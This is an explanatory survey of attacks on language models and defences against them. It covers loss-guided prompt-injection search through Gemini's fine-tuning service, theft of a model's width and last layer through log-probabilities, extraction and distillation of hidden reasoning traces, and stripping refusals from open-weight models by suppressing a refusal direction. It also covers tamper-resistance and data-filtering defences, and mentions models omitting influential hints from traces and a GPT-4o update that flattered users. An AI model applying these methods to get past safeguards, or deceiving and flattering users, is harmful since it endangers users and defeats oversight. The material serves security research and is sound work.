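A text the model is certain to write has a loss of zero, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9.

Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own examples, each of which pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. Google ran this training on its own computers. For each example, the service calculated the loss and then changed the weights according to

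w_new = w − η · ∇L.

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. Customers chose the learning rate, and the service reported the losses to them so they could tell whether training was working.

### Why an almost-zero update exposes the original model

Normally each update shifts the weights, so the losses reported later in a job come from a model that has already changed. If the customer sets the learning rate η almost to zero, the weights barely change, and every reported loss describes the original model that everybody else is using. The customer gets no useful fine-tuned model, but learns from the losses how likely the original model is to give a chosen answer to a chosen prompt. To check this, Labunets and colleagues ran the same job with many tiny learning rates, and the reported losses were identical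 to the last digit.

The service seemed to report K(x) − log P(y | x) rather than exactly L. K(x) is an unknown amount that depends on the prompt. It hardly mattered for long answers, where the reported losses tracked the true log-probabilities almost perfectly, but the signal was noisier for short ones. The researchers repeatedly made ten slightly different versions of a prompt and picked the one with the lowest reported loss. Their pick was usually near the top of the ten, though not always the best.

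Even a noisy signal helps an attacker a great deal. Suppose an injected instruction has a 0.1% chance of making the model give the answer the attacker wants, and a small change to the wording doubles that to 0.2%. Someone who sees only the model's answers would need thousands of tries to notice the improvement, but someone who sees the loss would notice it immediately, because the loss falls from 6.9 to 6.2. Seeing the loss therefore lets an attacker keep small improvements and build on them long before the attack succeeds. The four-number model showed the same difference between seeing scores and seeing only "accept" or "reject".

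Google's service returned the losses in shuffled order, which could have hidden which loss belonged to which example. But the service, like the random-sign sketch, reused one random choice. It shuffled the losses the same way for every job of a given size, so the researchers could work out the order once and reuse it.

### How much the losses helped

The researchers took 40 handwritten prompt injections from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests published by Meta. In each one, a user asks the model about a document, such as a web page or code, that contains a planted instruction. The researchers left out injections written in unusual encodings, which Gemini didn't follow. They then searched for tokens that would make the model more likely to follow each instruction when placed around it.

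OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. An attack counted as a failure if Gemini obeyed but also mentioned that the document contained a suspicious instruction. As a control, the researchers ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Target | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with real losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
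| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

The real losses raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points on each model, which is eight or nine of the 40 injections. The control shows that an attacker without them could still do a lot of damage. Part of the control's advantage over the original injections came from a clearer opening phrase, which the researchers gave to 15 ambiguous injections in both searches. Both searches also kept the best-scoring of many versions, which favours lucky scores, but luck doesn't explain much. When the researchers scored the injections again on a closely related version of 1.0 Pro, the success rates were 41% for the original injections, 64.5% for the control and 87.5% with the real losses.

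The attack did worst when the planted instruction was meant to send the user to a fake password-reset page. It succeeded in about 10% to 20% of those cases, perhaps because Google had trained the models to resist phishing.

Each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs, or about 15 hours for 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for 1.5 Flash. Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10.

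Google's own attacks on Gemini 1.5 had succeeded less often. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google's testers used internal access and 15 million queries to look for strings that made the model disclose sensitive information, and succeeded at most 9% of the time. The testers wanted strings that worked in many situations, whereas Labunets and colleagues fitted a new string to each injection, so the two results don't show that the outsiders had the better method.

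### Transfer to other Gemini models

Labunets and colleagues also report that the finished injections transferred well to models they had not been built for. The control makes the losses' contribution look less impressive.

| Built on | Used on | Original injection | Random numbers | Real losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
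| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

On 2.0 Flash, the newest model, random strings worked almost as well as strings chosen using the losses. The researchers suspect that this model is better at following instructions, including planted ones. In the table, using the losses added 0.5 to 11 points, compared with about 21 on the models that had leaked them. Most of what the attacker learned from the losses seems to have been specific to one model.

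### Google's fix and what it cost

The researchers told Google about the attack on 18 November 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. It set a minimum learning rate of 0.001, which ensures that training really changes the model, although it described this change as "capping the learning rate". It also set a minimum batch size of four. The service now processes at least four examples together before each update, so customers can no longer match a reported loss to a single example.

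Honest customers lost some control over their training. Small learning rates often make training more stable, and the best rate depends on how much data the customer has. Labunets and colleagues therefore doubt that restricting settings like this is a good general remedy, although they didn't measure how much worse it made training. They also don't expect scanning the training data to solve the problem, because attackers can disguise their examples. The attackers' jobs looked like ordinary fine-tuning, so Google couldn't easily have spotted them by their behaviour.

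The fix made new injections harder to find, but existing ones would keep working until Google retrained or replaced the model. An attacker who lost the signal entirely would succeed about as often as the control, which still worked 43.8% and 61.3% of the time.

### An earlier leak through output probabilities

Attackers can also use log-probabilities to guide a search if a service returns them with its answers. Several providers had removed or restricted this feature by the time of the Gemini attack, which is partly why Labunets and colleagues turned to fine-tuning. A year earlier, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues had used output probabilities to learn the size of a secret model and copy its last layer (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

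A language model's last layer turns a list of h activations into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The number h is the model's hidden width. If g is the list of activations and W is the table of weights in the last layer, the scores are

z = W · g.

The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the scores can't all vary independently. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h was at most 8,192 in the open models that Carlini and colleagues tested.

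A model with four tokens and a hidden width of two, whose activations are a and b, might give the tokens scores of a, b, a + b and 2a − b. An outsider who doesn't know the width might see the scores (1, 0, 1, 2) for one prompt and (0, 1, 1, −1) for another. Every other answer is a weighted sum of these two. The scores (3, 2, 5, 4), for example, are three times the first answer plus twice the second. The scores therefore vary in only two directions, so the width must be two.

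In a real model, answers after the first h add no new directions. Rounding errors blur this point, but it is still easy to find with slightly more than h answers. The method's estimate of the width was within one of the true value for five of six models with public weights. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and that model turned out to use only 757 dimensions at normal precision.

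The same answers reveal the last layer's weights, up to an unknown mixing of the h activations. The answers can't determine this mixing, because a model with differently mixed activations and a matching last layer would give identical scores.

No commercial service returned all the scores, but OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's score with a "logit bias" setting. Together, these features let an outsider recover the remaining scores. Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five models with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the correct width for each one.

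| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the width of the GPT-3.5 models. This did little to keep the width secret, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

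Knowing a model's width or last layer doesn't obviously help anyone make it misbehave, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. They knew of no way to extend the attack to the next layer, since their method works only on a purely linear step. The Gemini losses contained no weights, but they were far more useful for an attack because they measured how close the model was to doing what the attacker wanted.

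### Closing the second leak

The same researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says that they notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google later restricted the combined use of logit bias and log-probabilities, followed by OpenAI on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it was not exposed. An outsider can still recover each score by watching only which token ranks first as the bias changes, but this takes about 3.7 queries per score, whereas one query used to reveal four scores.

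Each of the stronger defences has a drawback. Removing logit bias would break some products, because developers use it to control what a model writes. Adding noise to the probabilities makes them less useful. Limiting the number of queries per prompt would require the company to track queries across all customers, because an attacker can open several accounts.

Finlayson and colleagues would rather keep the leak. The set of directions in which a model's scores can vary works as a signature that changes when the weights change. Outsiders can use it to check which model a company is running, and it would help them detect the unannounced changes that Rando and colleagues complained about.

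### What providers return in 2026

Both companies now offer less access to these signals, though not necessarily for security reasons. Google retired the last Gemini model that customers could fine-tune through the Gemini API in May 2025, about a month after the fix. *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, updated that November, says Google hopes to bring the feature back. Business customers can still fine-tune on Google's cloud platform, where they set a multiplier for the learning rate, according to Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones after 6 January 2027. Its announcement doesn't mention attacks.

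Google added log-probabilities to its cloud platform in July 2025, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". A customer called J_Kvt pointed out on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that they worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for newer models. The reply was that models in the 3.X series no longer return them and that this was intended.

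OpenAI's models return some log-probabilities if the customer turns off reasoning. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers who tested this reported getting them from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. According to an error message quoted there, reasoning models don't support them. According to OpenAI's developer guidance, customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If log-probabilities are still unavailable with reasoning on, those last two models don't return any.

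Honest developers notice when log-probabilities are no longer available. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, customers reported that their programs had suddenly stopped working. A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had used log-probabilities to judge how confident the model was in its answers, and asked whether anyone knew another way to do this.

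## Reasoning models that hide their reasoning from users

OpenAI withholds both log-probabilities and reasoning traces from customers who use its reasoning models. A trace is ordinary language that anyone could read, whereas the training losses that Google's service leaked were only numbers.

A reasoning model writes its trace first and then bases its answer on the prompt and the whole trace. In the trace, it may restate the question, try several approaches and check its results. The trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. It may also include text copied from material the user isn't supposed to see, such as confidential instructions from the company running the service.

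### What providers show in 2026

No setting returns the raw trace of a current Claude model, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but with the newest models they have to ask for it. If a customer tries to make one of these newest models repeat its reasoning in the answer, the service may refuse. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary, according to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

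OpenAI offers an optional summary in place of the raw trace. Google's Gemini models return an encrypted record of the reasoning and sometimes a summary, according to *Gemini thinking*. Anthropic and OpenAI also return encrypted traces, which a customer's program can send back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Both companies charge for every token of the trace, although customers can't read it.

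Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model can read everything it writes. OpenAI publishes one such model, gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how other firms that run the model can return its raw trace, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models won't do this "for the time being".

Anthropic's guide gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for its summaries but doesn't specify the kind of misuse. OpenAI's guidance mentions distillation, training one model on another's output to copy its abilities. A trace is better training material than an answer alone because it contains the intermediate steps. As a safeguard, OpenAI removes earlier reasoning from a conversation when a customer switches to a different model family or a less capable model. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) report in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that Anthropic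 accused several competitors in February 2026 of distilling its models on a large scale. They add that traces may also reveal confidential prompts, safety policies and private information.

The provider can still read the traces it hides from users. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, note that OpenAI has described the hidden trace as something to monitor. A monitor may find signs of misbehaviour there that don't appear in the answer. This gives the defender information that the attacker lacks, similar to the advantage Casper and colleagues expected developers to gain from white-box access. But the traces can be incomplete. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which models often failed to mention hints that had influenced their answers.

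### More reasoning and fewer successful attacks

Longer reasoning can itself protect a model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) increased the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training the models on the attacks or telling them what kind of attack to expect.

In many of the tests, the user gave the model a mathematics problem, and the attacker controlled a marked passage that the model had been told to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any given strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The success rate sometimes rose first, probably because a model has to solve the problem before it can multiply the answer by seven. In a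 test closer to everyday use, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to write "COMPROMISED". More reasoning cut the attacker's success rate to zero in most settings.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 prompts from the other four.

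| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

On average, the testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, while the three levels in between hardly differed. These averages are rough because there were only 20 successes at each level.

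Results for harmful requests depended on whether the attacker could adapt. Against 35 known tricks for getting around a model's safety rules, robustness rose almost steadily as the model reasoned more. But an AI attacker that could reword a request up to 25 times, learning from each failure, usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned. It often did so by removing the harmful intent from the request, and Zaremba and colleagues think the model may not have broken any rule by answering the reworded version. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but may not help when the rule is unclear.

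Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. The researchers found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable to attack, while o1-preview was much more resistant. They point out that a monitor could flag an unusually short reasoning trace.

Extra reasoning protected models less reliably against an attacker with white-box access. Zaremba and colleagues let such an attacker use gradients to choose the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which an ordinary customer can't do. More reasoning still helped in nearly all the tasks, but an attacker with no limit on those numbers soon succeeded almost every time. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, and that developers can increase the benefit by first training a model on attacks. The paper also notes that the benefit Zaremba and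 colleagues reported fades when attackers have gradients or can send images, though its own experiments still found some benefit there.

### Scoring the trace as well as the answer

These tests assumed that the attacker couldn't see the trace. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens without that assumption. They used 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, including versions of DeepSeek's R1, Qwen and Phi.

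The researchers controlled the length of each trace with a budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a trace reached its budget, they inserted an end-of-reasoning marker and the words "Final Answer:". If the model started to end its reasoning sooner, they inserted "Wait," and it continued.

The models faced three tasks:

- **Prompt injection.** The model received a main instruction and some data that contained an unrelated instruction. Robustness was the share of unrelated instructions that it ignored.
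- **Prompt extraction.** The prompt contained a secret key, and an attacker's message tried to get the model to reveal it. Robustness was the share of cases in which the key stayed secret.
- **Harmful requests.** The model received unsafe requests in 45 categories. Robustness was the share that it refused, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

Wu and colleagues first scored only the answers. They then scored only the traces, counting a failure whenever a trace contained unsafe or secret material, regardless of the answer. The table lists the examples they highlight and the changes as the budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

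| Task | Robustness of the answer | Robustness of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B: from about 35% to about 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: from about 90% to below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B: from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: down by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: around 70% throughout | Several models: down by 20% to 40% |

The two columns describe different models, but averages over all 12 models moved in the same directions. Answers became more robust on the first two tasks and stayed about as robust on harmful requests, while traces became less robust on all three.

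The answers improved mainly because the prompts contained explicit rules, such as an instruction to ignore any commands in the data. When the models could reason more, they were better at recognising when a rule applied. This agrees with Zaremba and colleagues' findings on clear and unclear rules.

The trace scores leave out the answer, so they make short budgets look safer than they were. A trace of 100 tokens has little room to mention a secret key, but QwQ-32B failed to protect the key in about 40% of its answers at that budget. Someone who could read both the trace and the answer would have obtained the key at least that often. Robustness against such a reader would therefore be lower at short budgets than the trace scores suggest, and could fall less as the budget grew.

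### A small risk at every token

Wu and colleagues explain the decline with a short calculation. Suppose that each token in the trace has at least a probability p of being one that an attacker could exploit, such as part of a secret. The chance of avoiding such a token is then at most 1 − p each time, and the chance of avoiding it L times in a row is at most (1 − p)^L. The risk that a trace of L tokens contains at least one is therefore at least

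1 − (1 − p)^L.

Let p be 0.0001, or one in 10,000. For 100 tokens, the minimum risk is

1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.010,

or about 1%. For 16,000 tokens it is

1 − 0.9999^16,000 ≈ 0.798,

or about 80%. A risk that is negligible at any one token becomes a probable failure over a long trace.

Part of the argument holds for any value of p. A trace keeps its earlier tokens as it grows, so a bad token can't disappear. The researchers lengthened traces by making the model continue, so apart from chance variation between runs, the trace scores could only stay level or fall. Their "inverse scaling law" is therefore partly a result of how they measured robustness, though the experiment was still needed to measure how far the scores would fall.

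The formula also makes the strong assumption that the risk never drops below p, whatever the model has already written. A model may be most likely to repeat a planted instruction near the start, when it goes over the prompt, and much less likely to return to it after deciding to ignore it. The risk also differs between prompts, so some traces may fail early and others hardly ever.

The figures for R1-Qwen-14B suggest that the risk per token was not constant. The model failed on about 10% of prompts within 100 tokens, which would imply a p of about 0.001. At that rate, about 93% of traces would fail within 2,500 tokens, and robustness at 16,000 tokens would be almost zero. Wu and colleagues put it at below 20%, which suggests that some traces were still clean. A p of 0.0001 would fit the final score better, but it would give 99% robustness at 100 tokens instead of 90%.

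### What an attacker gains from reading the trace

Wu and colleagues note that a trace that counts as a failure doesn't necessarily help an attacker, and that its usefulness depends on the task. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the model's final output, so a planted instruction that appears only in the trace matters less in practice. In prompt extraction, the attacker wants the secret itself and can copy it from the trace. With a harmful request, the trace may contain detailed unsafe instructions even if the model then refuses.

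The drop from about 90% to below 20% therefore occurred in the task where reading the trace matters least. The fall of roughly 60% in prompt extraction is more worrying, but a company can avoid much of the risk by keeping passwords and keys out of the prompt.

The experiment also differs from the football matches, in which an adversary read its target's activations and learned to play better. None of the attackers Wu and colleagues tested used a trace to improve the next attempt. Their results show what the trace gives away directly, but not how much it would help someone design an attack.

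Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoRAN* that hiding a model's reasoning trace lowered the success rate of an automated attack by only about 2 to 6 percentage points. The attack still succeeded at least 86% of the time without the trace, so seeing it could not have helped much. The trace might matter more to a weaker attack or against a more robust model.

### Whether hiding the trace works

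Hiding the trace keeps most users from reading secrets or unsafe instructions in it, but it can't undo anything the model does while reasoning. Some reasoning models call tools, such as a search engine, before they finish the trace, and an unsafe call would do the same damage whether or not the attacker could read the trace. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools while reasoning, then planting instructions to make unsafe calls. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the robustness of one Phi-4 reasoning model fell from 100% to about 87%. The models had no real tools, so the result is only preliminary evidence of how a working agent would behave.

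Attackers can sometimes extract hidden traces. Wu and colleagues describe a competition by the security company Gray Swan AI in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their reasoning. Each model did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden traces nearly word for word on 30.8% to 66.4% of test questions, depending on which of three open models they attacked. They also obtained long traces from commercial models, but couldn't check them because they didn't have the originals.

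Providers can fix particular leaks, and Qu and colleagues mention an earlier one that the affected companies had fixed by August 2026. Until providers fix a leak, even the lowest of these recovery rates would be enough for many purposes, because someone looking for a secret key needs to succeed only once and someone collecting training material can discard the failures.

A competitor who wants to copy a model's abilities may not need its real reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write plausible reasoning for a question when given only another model's answer. They compared this reasoning with R1's actual traces, scoring token overlap from 0 to 100. It scored 49, and also giving the model summaries raised this only to 53. A model without this training, prompted for the same reasoning, scored 38 from answers alone, so much of the overlap may come from words that any solution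 would use.

The substitutes were useful for training even though they weren't exact copies. OpenAI had hidden the raw traces of GPT-5.4 mini, so Zhang and colleagues made substitutes from its answers and summaries, with the help of a much weaker reasoning model. A small Qwen model trained on these substitutes solved 31.6% of a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, compared with 19.7% when it was trained on the weaker model's own traces.

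This kind of substitute can't reliably reveal a secret key that appears in neither the answer nor the summary, so hiding the trace protects the contents of a prompt better than it protects the model's abilities.

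## Language models whose weights are public

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its reasoning traces, output probabilities, losses, activations and gradients, all of which the companies in the last two sections hid or restricted. They can also change the model, which causes most of the damage. Defences for open models mainly try to make harmful changes difficult.

### What a copy of the weights allows

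Someone with the weights can compute exact losses and gradients directly, whereas the attack on Gemini had to go through a fine-tuning service, which was slower. They can also practise attacks for months on a private computer without anyone noticing, overwrite activations while the model runs, or retrain the weights on their own examples.

Publishing a model's weights also removes the provider's other protections. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that developers of closed models combine safety training with content filters and enforceable usage rules. A developer can publish filters alongside an open model, but users can leave them out.

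Some closed models can also be retrained. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open models, cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the training data, ban the customer or withdraw the service. Retraining can also remove safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that common, harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals.

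A developer can't take back an open model. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version, but it could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open model gpt-oss-120b. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

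### Refusal and a single direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that these refusals depend largely on one direction in the model's activations. The activations at any one stage are a list of numbers, often several thousand, that mark a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of the numbers, as north-east is a fixed mixture of north and east.

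The researchers studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction required no retraining and no examples of harmful answers, and it had little effect on the models' other abilities.

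Some protection came from the system prompt instead of the weights, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the prompt out. An altered Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and to 79.9% without it.

*Minionese* (2026) describes later studies that found many directions that can control refusal, and a separate direction that reflects whether the model treats a request as harmful. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they use distinct directions with a shared core. In tests from 2026, suppressing one direction at a time still removed most refusals from ordinary models.

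### Altered copies in circulation

Removing refusals no longer takes much expertise. The Financial Times used a free program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, republished by The Irish Times, 2026). The program's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

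Both totals are the creator's own figures, and downloads don't measure the number of users, since one person may download several models or never run them. The totals also cover only one program. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", the usual term for this kind of alteration, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

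How people use these models is harder to establish, because the models run on users' own computers, where developers can't see the requests. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) contains only anecdotes, such as X users who said they had used altered models to generate pornography. The evidence of harm is clearer for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

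### Training a model to resist retraining

Since developers can't stop people from changing a published model, some have tried to publish models that are hard to change in harmful ways. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the aim is to make safeguards harder to undo.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted adversarial training for this purpose. Their method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacker gains as little as possible. If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated retraining, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

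a · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + b · L_retain(θ).

L_TR is low when the attack fails to restore the unwanted behaviour, and E averages L_TR over several kinds of attack. L_retain is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities, and a and b weight the two goals.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When trained with an objective from earlier work that aims to maximize the attacker's loss, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply for only the first few weight updates of retraining. The loss then fell and the attacker recovered. This resembles the image defences that disabled a gradient without correcting the errors behind it. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the model to keep its predictions of the forbidden text as uncertain as possible throughout the simulated attack.

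They tested TAR on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model with up to 26 retraining attacks. Most of these lasted 500 steps, although the simulated attacks used in TAR's training had lasted only 64. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous subjects that the model answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No defence | Best earlier defence, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
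|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR withstood most of the attacks but was less reliable against some that trained only a small set of added weights or used unusual learning rates. It also lowered the model's score on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. A version meant to preserve refusals was much less effective. After attackers retrained the models, this version gave harmful answers about 64% of the time, compared with about 73% for the ordinary model.

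Outside tests were less favourable. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), Qi and colleagues found that changing the random seed, training program or set of examples could overturn the original conclusions about TAR. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of examples or more, but that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

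In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack against 21 open models, including five with published defences, and searched for the most damaging settings of each attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, because a harmful but incompetent model is of little use to an attacker. They rated answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. Every model scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack. The TAR defence lowered this score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

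Zloczower and colleagues strengthened the attack simply by training for longer. They applied six other defences to four models and retrained each combination at three learning rates, passing three times through 9,000 harmful examples. All 72 models were more harmful after retraining than before. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability.

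The researchers attribute these failures to the order in which the developer and attacker act. The developer designs a defence against an attacker with a limited budget and can't change the defence after release. The attacker can decide how long to train after seeing the finished weights. KataGo's developers, by contrast, could respond to each new attack with another round of training.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out that models already have much of the harmful knowledge they need, so retraining often does little more than remove refusals. They suppressed refusal directions in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model with and without two defences. One of these, SEAM, is meant to ruin a model's general ability if anyone retrains it on harmful examples.

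| Defence | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers, refusal suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

The test favored the attacker, who could try 96 variations on each request and needed only one to work. With 20 variations chosen at random, the attack's success rate against TAR was 19%. TAR therefore gave substantial protection against an attack it wasn't designed for, while SEAM gave little.

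Newer defences simulate stronger attackers. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each simulated attack for several rounds of defence. This makes it practical to simulate many more steps. Its developers report that PATCHER also works against attackers who retrain all the weights. The results of Zloczower and colleagues suggest that the important test will be an attack much longer than the simulated ones.

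### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For the strictest version, they first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology. This filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents and had no noticeable effect on unrelated abilities.

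The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps, 20 times the usual length in the TAR tests. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful subjects. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

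This is a large improvement over earlier defences, but 10,000 steps is still a small obstacle for a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. Casper and colleagues doubt that even thousands of steps would be a meaningful barrier, though finding suitable training material might be one.

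Attackers can also get around filtering without retraining the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right text could often read it without a model's help, so this weakness matters most if the model can find or combine information better than its user can.

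### Newer tests of filtering

In October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged this result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They used the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same outputs but respond differently to retraining. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a·b, and an attacker wants to change the product from 1 to 2 using gradient descent on the loss ½(ab − 2)² with a learning rate of 0.01. If a = 1 and b = 1, one step raises both to 1.01 and the product to 1.02. If a = 10 and b = 0.1, the model initially gives the same outputs, but one step changes a to 10.001 and b to 0.2, which raises the product to 2.0002 and nearly completes the attack.

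Language models contain pairs of weight matrices that can be rescaled in a similar way. Rosati and colleagues rescaled such pairs in the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, then retrained the model on hazardous-biology questions for 293 steps.

| Model | Correct on questions used for retraining | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
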